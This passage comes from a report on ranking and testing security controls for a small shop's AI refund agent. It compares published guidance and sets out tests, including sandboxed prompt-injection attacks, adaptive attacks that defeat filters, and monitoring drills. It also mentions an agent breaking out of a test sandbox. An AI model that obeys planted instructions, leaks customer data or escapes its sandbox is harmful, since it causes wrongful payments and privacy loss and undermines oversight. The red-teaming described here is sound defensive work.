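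NIST's main objection is that organisations differ too much. A hospital, a retailer and a power company use AI for different purposes, under different rules and with security programmes of different maturity. The shop's calculation supports this objection, because the best order changed when the shop couldn't narrow permissions, and a single level for each outcome can't show that kind of change.

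NIST also worries that profiles could conflict. An organisation might use the AI profile together with one for its industry, and the two might assign different priorities to the same outcome. Each organisation would then resolve the conflict in its own way, and companies in the same industry would lose the common language that profiles are meant to provide. Profiles for other technologies, including satellite networks and navigation systems, already omit priorities.

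NIST also argues that printed levels would make the profile look dated, because AI changes so fast that today's priorities may soon be routine. This is more convincing for advice on choosing an AI monitor, which could be out of date within months, than for restricting permissions, which security teams have done for decades and will surely go on doing.

Priority levels can hurt or help a request for budget. NIST fears that a manager could use a low priority level to refuse money for a control an organisation badly needs. At the shop, the owner might cite level 3 to reject the engineers' request for time to verify which customer is making each request. But the engineers could cite level 1 to support their request for 15 days to narrow permissions. Without the levels, they would have to argue for both requests from the written reasons.

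The published summary of comments doesn't show much demand for removing the levels. Every theme NIST lists is a request to change, extend or explain them. NIST says its preference is based on the feedback, and individual comments may well have favoured removal. But better definitions and a published method could address most of the complaints it describes.

NIST is probably right that one ranking can't serve every organisation, but official guidance could still give some order. It could rank controls separately for each type of AI system or state which controls depend on others. Dependencies vary much less than priorities do, since an alert rule that reads a log needs that log whether it runs in a hospital or a shop. Some commenters proposed another compromise, a set of minimum standards for areas such as monitoring data, agents' privileges and recovery tests. A small team could start from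 those standards without anyone having to rank all 106 outcomes.

### Other ways of sorting the controls

NIST has a second project that could rank controls by type of system. SP 800-53 is its large catalogue of security controls, and an overlay is a selection from that catalogue, adjusted for a particular technology. Overlays for AI are optional, and NIST intends them to help organisations prioritise the most critical controls. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* lists five planned uses: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. The single-agent overlay would suit the shop well.

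The shop can't use it yet. NIST originally hoped to issue the first draft overlay early in the US fiscal year that began in October 2025. By May 2026, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026), NIST expected to release the predictive AI draft in the summer, the agent draft in late summer or early autumn, and final versions by 2027. But when NIST updated the project page on 20 October, the only overlay text there was an annotated outline for predictive AI, dating from January.

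The overlays may also be too demanding for small firms. NIST assumes that users already have an organisation-wide security programme, a stated tolerance for risk, controls in place for their other systems and a way to check those controls. Large companies and government departments are more likely to meet these conditions than a small online shop.

Guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA arranges ten voluntary practices by the stages of an incident, from preparation through detection, response and recovery to reporting. The numbering roughly reflects when each practice matters, not its priority. Collecting and retaining evidence is fifth, under response, but an organization has to turn on logging before an incident to have evidence to collect.

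The guide from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners comes closer to giving small teams a usable order. It separates early work from later work by listing 18 prerequisites, but a team that can't meet them all still has to choose among them.

It also advises organisations to begin with low-risk tasks. Riskier tasks can then wait for the controls they need. The shop could launch its agent with order lookup alone, which would still carry a privacy risk, and add refunds once the payment limit works. Until then, staff would spend nearly seven hours a day on refunds. That is expensive, but it prevents wrongful refunds by the agent without using any of the engineers' 60 days.

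The Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit, sorts controls by the kind of organisation that needs them. Its CIS Controls contain 153 safeguards in three implementation groups. The first group has 56 safeguards for organisations with little security expertise, the second adds 74 and the third adds 23. In 2026, CIS published guides that apply the controls to AI.

The CIS groups imply an order. The first group includes listing user accounts, restricting administrators' privileges and collecting basic logs. Central log storage, regular log reviews and central alerts come in the second. This order also suits the shop, which needs access limits and simple logs before monitoring. But CIS leaves the inventory of service accounts, the accounts that software uses to log in, until the second group. These accounts are the closest equivalent to an agent's identity, which Megas and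 colleagues put at level 1. The difference is understandable, since CIS designed the groups for whole organisations and many small firms have few service accounts. A firm that runs an agent should list these accounts early, whichever group it belongs to.

Two other professional lists cover a broad range of controls but do little to rank them. The SANS Institute, a security training company, divides its *Critical AI Security Guidelines* into six categories, including access controls, data protection and monitoring. The AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, lists 243 control objectives in 18 domains. It labels each objective with the threats it addresses and the parties responsible for it, such as the model's supplier or the customer. A team could use those labels to remove the objectives its supplier should handle and then rank the rest.

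| Guidance | Main readers | How it sorts the controls | Order of access, logs and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megas and colleagues | Any organisation that uses or builds AI | Three priority levels | Some of each at level 1 |
| NIST overlays | Organisations with a security programme | By type of AI system | None published for agents |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Mainly developers of highly capable agents | By stage of an incident | None, as the numbers follow time |
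| Six-agency guide | Designers, vendors and operators of agents | Prerequisites, then stages of deployment | Minimal privileges before launch, otherwise none |
| CIS Controls | Organisations of all sizes | Three groups by type of organisation | Basic access and logs, then log reviews and alerts |
| SANS guidelines | Teams that deploy AI | Six categories | None |
| Cloud Security Alliance matrix | Suppliers and users of AI services | By domain, threat and responsible party | None |

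All of these lists that rank their controls put access limits in the first group. The NIST draft and the CIS Controls put basic logs there too. The lists differ more on monitoring, with the NIST draft putting some of it at level 1 and CIS leaving most of it for later. None of the lists compares a control's benefit with the days it takes to implement.

The agreement among the lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all rest mainly on expert judgement and the experts read one another's work. For example, the NIST profile and the practices from the three US agencies both build on the Cybersecurity Framework, so they shouldn't count as independent support for the same control. A team can reasonably use the lists to check its own order for omissions, and rely on its own records when they support a different order.

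### Legal duties that override a team's order

The European Union's AI Act requires logging in "high-risk" systems, which include AI that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. The provider, the company that supplies such a system, must build it to record events automatically throughout its life. Both the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must keep any logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, especially on data protection, requires something different.

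Deployers of high-risk systems have to monitor them according to the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee them. A team therefore can't postpone all its logging and monitoring until it has finished with permissions, even if it calculates that permissions should come first.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. A company that signs a three-year contract for a recruitment agent today will still be using it when the rules take effect, so it should check now that it can obtain and keep the logs.

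The shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, but it might be if it also decided which customers could buy on credit. The shop would then have to include the log in its plan. With 60 days, this would change nothing because the best set already contains the log. With 35 days, the log would replace short-lived credentials, and the best set would be permissions, approval and the log. On the earlier estimates, the residual loss would rise from about $145,000 to $200,000. The shop would have to accept the higher loss or find ten more days.

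The shop might also need to change its retention plan, which deletes the full text of most conversations after 90 days. If the system generates that text automatically as part of its logs, the shop would have to keep it for at least six months, unless data protection law required earlier deletion.

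## Testing whether the chosen controls protect the system

The shop ordered its work by guessing how much each control would help, and the published lists are based mainly on expert judgement. Once the first controls are running, the engineers can start measuring how much they help. Four tests are small enough for a team of two to run.

| Test | Engineers' days | What it can show | What it can't show |
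|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated attacks with one control switched off | 3 | How far the control reduces the success of those attacks | How often real attackers will try, or how |
| Planted harmless events | 1 | Whether an alert arrives and how long containment takes | Whether the monitor would notice something unfamiliar |
| Set questions answered from the logs alone | 1 | Whether the records exist and staff can interpret them | Whether anyone would have noticed the incident |
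| Review of unused permissions | 1 | Which access the shop can remove without disrupting current work | Whether the remaining access is safe |

The shop's plan already includes time for rehearsing containment and searching the logs. The simulated attacks and the permission review add four days, which is little time for checking the plan's largest estimated saving, the one from narrow permissions.

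### Simulated attacks in a sandbox

The engineers copy the agent into a sandbox, keeping the same model, instructions and gateway rules as the live agent. The customers are fictional, the payment system moves no money and the email system delivers nothing. An agent under test may break out, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, so the sandbox should hold no real keys and connect only to the model's supplier. NIST, NSA and CISA advise using AI systems as attackers only where actions outside the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems.

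The test then has five steps:

1. Write a set of attacks, each with an outcome that a program can check, such as a refund on test order 12.
2. Write a set of ordinary customer requests as well.
3. Run both sets with every control on, then with every control off.
4. Switch off one control, run both sets, switch it back on and move to the next.
5. Reset the agent's memory and the test records after every trial, so that one attack can't affect another.

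The program should count successes from the sandbox's payment and email records. *SoK* warns against using the system under test to grade its own results, and an agent's statement that it refused a request is poor evidence that it made no payment.

Unless the team also runs the attacks with every control off, it can't tell whether the controls or the model stopped them. *AutoDojo* tested agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and found that the standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence added to that model would have seemed almost perfect.

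The ordinary requests show how much useful work a control blocks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, Shi and colleagues' permission system. Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, but it also cut the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. The agent used a small, weak model, so the drop in completed tasks would probably be smaller with a better model.

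### Why one control at a time is not enough

Suppose planted text tells the shop's agent to find another customer's address and email it to a stranger. Two controls stand in the way. The lookup check lets the agent read only the orders of the customer who logged in, and the email rule lets it write only to that customer. The engineers run 200 such attacks on each combination, with these invented results:

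| Controls switched on | Attacks that revealed an address |
|---|---|
| Both | 0 of 200 |
| Lookup check only | 0 of 200 |
| Email rule only | 4 of 200 |
| Neither | 80 of 200 |

A team that switched off one control at a time would see only the first three rows. Removing the email rule changes nothing. Removing the lookup check lets four more attacks succeed, because the agent puts the address in its chat reply instead of an email. The team might conclude that neither control matters much and drop both, and 40% of these attacks would then succeed.

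The last row also shows that either control alone stops at least 95% of these attacks, so the shop can install one now and spend its next days protecting against a different kind of harm. The second control is still worth adding later as a backup in case someone misconfigures the first.

Switching off controls one at a time can count the same faults twice when the controls depend on each other. If the alert rules catch 30 of 40 planted faults, switching off either the rules or the log they read loses all 30. Crediting each control with 30 would give a total of 60 faults caught, when only 40 were planted.

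Five controls can be switched on or off in 32 combinations. Testing with all of them on, all off, each one off alone and each pair off requires only 17. The shop can save more time by limiting the pair tests to controls that could each stop the same attack.

### How many trials are enough

Attack success varies by chance, because a model may respond differently to the same text. For two configurations with true success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of trials each one needs is roughly

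*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a nonexistent difference to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 10% and 5%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or 432 trials of each configuration.

| True success rates | Trials of each configuration |
|---|---|
| 40% and 10% | 29 |
| 20% and 10% | 196 |
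| 10% and 5% | 432 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,313 |

*SoK* suggests a budget of about 100 trials for each type of attack. That is plenty to detect a control that cuts the attack success rate from 40% to 10%, but it would detect a drop from 10% to 5% only about a quarter of the time. Even if none of 100 attacks succeeds, the true rate could be as high as 3%. At that rate, about two of the 73 attacks the shop expects in a year would succeed.

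The trials are cheap to run. A session that sends the model's whole input at each of ten steps uses about 275,000 tokens, so 864 sessions would cost about £240 at £1 per million tokens. Writing enough different attacks takes longer, but the variety is needed because running one text 432 times measures the agent's resistance to that text and gives little evidence about its resistance to others.

Some test results can be interpreted without statistics. The gateway should never allow a refund above £100 without approval, so if even one gets through during testing, the check has a fault.

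### Attacks tailored to the system

The formula deals with chance, but a large test can still mislead if its attacks are too easy. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in January 2025 and updated that December, describes tests that CAISI staff ran on an agent using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used AgentDojo, which simulates workplaces including an office, a bank and a travel service. The model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor.

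CAISI's staff then worked with testers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and measured them on others, so that the attacks couldn't succeed merely by fitting the practice cases. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in the other three simulated workplaces, so an attacker may not need to know much about a particular company.

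The 81% applies to one model from October 2024 and shouldn't be taken as an estimate for a current one. The gap between 11% and 81% is more useful, because the agent was the same in both tests and only the attacks changed.

CAISI also tried a set of five malicious tasks repeatedly, and the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would succeed almost every time, so attacks must have failed consistently in some cases. Repeating an attack therefore gives less information than trying a new one. The average also doesn't show the large differences between tasks. Running a malicious program often succeeded and could do great damage, while sending a harmless email to a stranger would do very little. The shop should report its results for refunds, addresses and emails separately.

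Later studies found the same gap for products and techniques designed to stop prompt injection.

| Study | Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Attacker Moves Second* | Two ways of wording the model's input | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| *AutoDojo* | PIGuard, a filter for hostile text | 0% | 28% |
| *AutoDojo* | DRIFT, which limits the agent's actions and uses a model as a judge | 2.6% | 6.4% |
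| Narisetty and colleagues | Progent, which checks permissions | 4.2% | 2.6% |

An adaptive attack changes in response to what has failed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used an automated search, and people also found hundreds of successful attacks on the two techniques in its table row. *AutoDojo* gave its attacker much less help. The attacker had six rounds of revision and was told only whether each attempt had worked, but it still defeated PIGuard more than a quarter of the time on GPT-4o mini.

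*AutoDojo* also found that PIGuard let through 17.3% of attacks when the user had specified the whole action, but 54.2% when the user had told the agent to do whatever some outside text required. The shop should therefore include tests in which a customer's note, rather than a direct question, determines what the agent does next.

Defences that limit actions mostly held up better than those that look for hostile text. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern across more than 20,000 attacks on nine setups meant to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary code checked the model's replies, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. This success may not carry over to other harms, because a program can search for a known secret more easily than it can judge whether a customer deserves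 a refund.

A low success rate for an adaptive attack can also mean that the attacker was weak. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that develops security tools for agents, acknowledge that this may be true of their Progent result. They tried one style of handwritten adaptive attack, and it succeeded less often than the fixed attack, perhaps because it was less persuasive to the agent.

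*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) shows how much test results depend on the attacker. Teams of AI agents attacked Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios, with Google's defences outside the model switched off. When three less capable Gemini models ran the attack, Argon resisted in every scenario for at least 150 attempts, so a team testing with only one of them would have reported perfect protection. When Argon also ran the attack, the target resisted in 87% of scenarios for 150 attempts, and in 66% when the attackers were allowed the full 320.

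A score against fixed attacks therefore overstates protection, especially for controls that try to recognise an attack. The shop can still use fixed attacks to notice when something has got worse. To judge how good a control is, it should also give an authorised tester a day in the sandbox to revise the attacks that failed, then score the revised attacks on cases the tester hasn't worked with. The shop can give the attacks harmless goals, as Kurakin and colleagues did, such as retrieving an unrelated entry in a health record. This avoids writing dangerous material and tests whether the agent follows planted instructions at all, not just whether it recognises a theft.

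### Planted events and the time to containment

Simulated attacks measure prevention, so the shop tests detection and response by planting harmless events in the live system, such as a £1 refund to a test customer with no matching gateway record. The owner and the payment company know about the test in advance, but the engineer on call does not. Someone else records when the event happened, when the alert arrived, when a person looked at it and when the refund tool stopped.

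*SoK* defines time to contain as the time from the start of an incident to its containment, and recommends reporting the slowest cases as well as the median. Suppose the shop runs ten drills. The six in working hours take 9, 12, 14, 15, 18 and 22 minutes, and the four at night take 310, 405, 430 and 520 minutes. The median is only 20 minutes, but a fault that pays out 30 wrongful £35 refunds an hour would cost £350 in 20 minutes and £9,100 in 520. To fix this, the shop needs an automatic pause that works at night rather than a more accurate monitor.

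The separate times show where the delay occurs. If the alert arrives within a minute and nobody looks at it for seven hours, better detection rules won't help. If an engineer looks at once but takes 40 minutes to find the off switch, the shop needs a clearer procedure and more practice.

A monitor that misses a quarter of planted events would still catch ten in a row about one time in 18, so a perfect score on ten events is weaker evidence than it seems. The engineers should also vary the events, since a fixed rule that catches one £1 refund will catch the next identical one too. Planted events cover only the kinds of misuse someone thought to test, so good results don't show that the monitor would detect an unfamiliar kind.

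### Answering questions from the logs alone

For the log exercise, one engineer chooses two old conversations and one simulated attack and writes down what happened in each. The other engineer has an hour to answer ten set questions using only the logs. The questions might cover which customer was logged in, what the agent read before it acted, which version of the rules allowed the refund, whether the money left the account, and whether any other conversation contained the same text.

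Each answer counts as right, wrong or "can't tell". Suppose seven are right, two are "can't tell" and one is wrong. The two "can't tell" answers may have simple causes, such as a missing field or text the shop has already deleted. The wrong answer is more worrying because in a real incident the shop might act on it, for example by blaming a customer for something an employee did. At least one case should involve misuse of a valid identity, because the logs of such an attack can look normal.

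The exercise tests records and the people reading them, but not decisions about whom to tell, which delayed OpenAI's notice to the Australian government. A tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an imaginary incident, covers those decisions. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* provides scenarios from two exercises held with companies and other governments. Those exercises examined how participants respond to a multistage AI incident and what information they share. The scenarios are larger than a shop needs, but the two engineers and the owner could adapt one and discuss it for half an hour after the log questions.

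### Permissions that nobody uses

For the last test, which needs no attack, the engineers check the order, email and payment systems directly to list every permission the agent's keys grant. They then count how often the agent used each one in the past 90 days.

Suppose the list has 14 permissions and the agent used nine. The other five let it cancel orders, change delivery addresses, export the customer list, read staff notes and send a message to all customers. The shop can remove the first four, run its ordinary test requests in the sandbox, and then watch for refusals in the live system for two weeks. The shop may still want to be able to message all customers about a product recall, but staff can hold that permission instead of the agent.

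The review should cover the limits on values as well as the tools. If the largest refund in 90 days was £70, a £100 limit allows a mistake or an attacker to cause a larger refund than the system has needed to make.

Checking which permissions have been used is the test most likely to produce an immediate improvement, but it can't prove which ones are needed. A thief may have used an unneeded permission, and some necessary work happens only once a year. The Australian Signals Directorate's procurement scenario shows how excess access develops. An organisation grants an agent broad access to reduce friction and checks that access only at launch, while other agents come to rely on the first.

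### What insurance claims show about ordinary controls

A sandbox can't show whether a control reduces real losses. Insurers have some evidence on this for ordinary computer systems, because they know which customers made a claim and what precautions those customers reported.

*Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023 by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, combined questionnaires with a year of claims and reported incidents from November 2020. For each control, it divided the incident rate among organisations without the control by the rate among those with it. A result of 2 means that organisations without the control had twice the incident rate.

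| Control | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings on computers | 5.58 |
| Management of administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 |
| Advanced protection software on computers | 2.23 |
| Security monitoring with alert thresholds | 2.19 |
| Repair of serious software flaws within seven days | 2.19 |
| A second proof of identity, in all three areas covered | 1.44 |

Taken literally, this supports putting secure settings and access limits before monitoring. But the top control's ratio depends on the unusual 4% of organisations that didn't have it. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 organisations, if 29 of the 960 with the control and 7 of the 40 without it made a claim, the ratio would be about 5.8. With three fewer claims among the 40, it would be about 3.3.

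A larger problem is that a useless control can appear to work if better-run firms are more likely to buy it. Suppose half of all firms are well run, and 2% of these make a claim each year, compared with 10% of the others. If 80% of the well-run firms buy the useless control and only 20% of the others do, firms with it have a claim rate of 3.6% and firms without it 8.4%. The ratio is 2.3, which is higher than the real figure for security monitoring.

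The bias can also run the other way. Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, point out that firms often invest after a breach, so firms with more precautions can also have more attacks. That may be why requiring a second proof of identity from administrators scored 0.85 in Marsh McLennan's data, as if it raised the risk. To address this in a survey of Israeli firms, Gandal and colleagues used an instrumental variable, which is a factor that affects incidents only by changing how much firms invest in precautions. This can help isolate the effect of the precautions themselves.

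Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that organisations that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. A rehearsal can't stop an intruder from getting in, so much of that difference probably comes from other things these organisations do well. Marsh McLennan mentions "secondary benefits" of planning, such as stronger use of other controls.

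Security monitoring ranked third in 2025, while management of administrator rights, which ranked second in 2023, was not in the top five. Computer Weekly cautions that too much had changed between the two studies for a direct comparison. Neither ranking is a good reason for a small team to reorder its work.

Woods and Seymour (2023) reviewed studies of this kind in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* and found more agreement. Reducing the number of systems exposed to attack consistently came first, followed by prompt software updates. Removing an agent's unused tools is only analogous to reducing the number of exposed systems.

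No published study seems to match insurance claims with the controls on AI agents. IBM's breach surveys come closest, but they also can't separate the effect of a control from the effect of being a better-run firm. If 4% of firms without a control and 2% of firms with it made an AI-related claim each year, a proper comparison would need about 1,140 firms in each group, based on the sample-size formula for trials, and all of them would have to run reasonably similar agents.

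Until such data exist, the firm's own tests are better evidence of cause and effect, because they compare the same agent with and without a control, so the quality of the firm can't explain the difference.

### Which results should change the order

In the earlier calculation, permissions stay in the best 35-day plan unless they remove only about a fifth as much loss as the shop assumed. For prompt injection, that means a 12% reduction instead of 60%. If 40% of simulated attacks succeed without permissions, 16% would succeed with them under the assumed effect, and about 35% under the weaker one. Fewer than 100 trials of each configuration would distinguish these two success rates.

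By contrast, approval ranks below short-lived credentials if it stops 36% of the loss from injection instead of the assumed 40%. Telling 36% from 40% would take about 2,300 trials of each, with a person judging every one, so the shop can't realistically settle that order by testing.

| Result | Change to the plan |
|---|---|
| Permissions stop almost none of the attacks | Look for a fault first. If there is none, use the 35-day plan of approval, log and alert rules |
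| Two controls stop the same attacks | Install the quicker one and postpone the other |
| Nobody responds to alerts at night | Add an automatic pause before improving detection |
| Staff can't answer a question from the logs | Fix the record before writing alert rules that use it |
| The agent has unused access to money or customer data | Remove the access immediately |
| A control blocks many ordinary requests | Narrow its rules, and count the extra staff time as a cost |

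The engineers should weight each result by the harm that attack would do before they put it into the calculation, because a control that stops 90% of attacks may still miss the most expensive ones.

### When to test again

A test result applies to the version of the agent that the engineers tested. A new model may resist old attacks but be vulnerable to new ones, and a new tool gives an attacker another target. The shop should repeat tests when the agent changes, with a fixed schedule as a fallback.

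| Test | Repeat after | At least |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 fixed attacks and 50 ordinary requests | Any change to the model, instructions, tools or rules | Monthly |
| Revised attacks by a tester, with controls switched off | A new model or a new tool | Yearly |
| Timed containment drill | A change to the alerts or the people on call | Quarterly, sometimes at night |
| Questions answered from the logs | A change to the log's format or retention | Twice a year |
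| Permission review | Any new tool or key | Quarterly |

The monthly run matters most for a rented model, because the supplier may update the model even when the shop changes nothing. Once the engineers automate the run, reading the results should take them only a few minutes.

*SoK* suggests blocking a release if it raises attack success by more than two percentage points for any type of attack. If the true success rate is 5% and each version gets only 100 trials, about a fifth of harmless releases would fail that check by chance. The shop can respond to such a rise by running several hundred more trials, and block the release immediately only if an attack gets past a rule that should have made it impossible.

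Real incidents and near-misses should be added to the fixed attacks as they happen. The gift note that cost the shop £85 belongs in the first set, along with a few notes that make the same false claim in other words.
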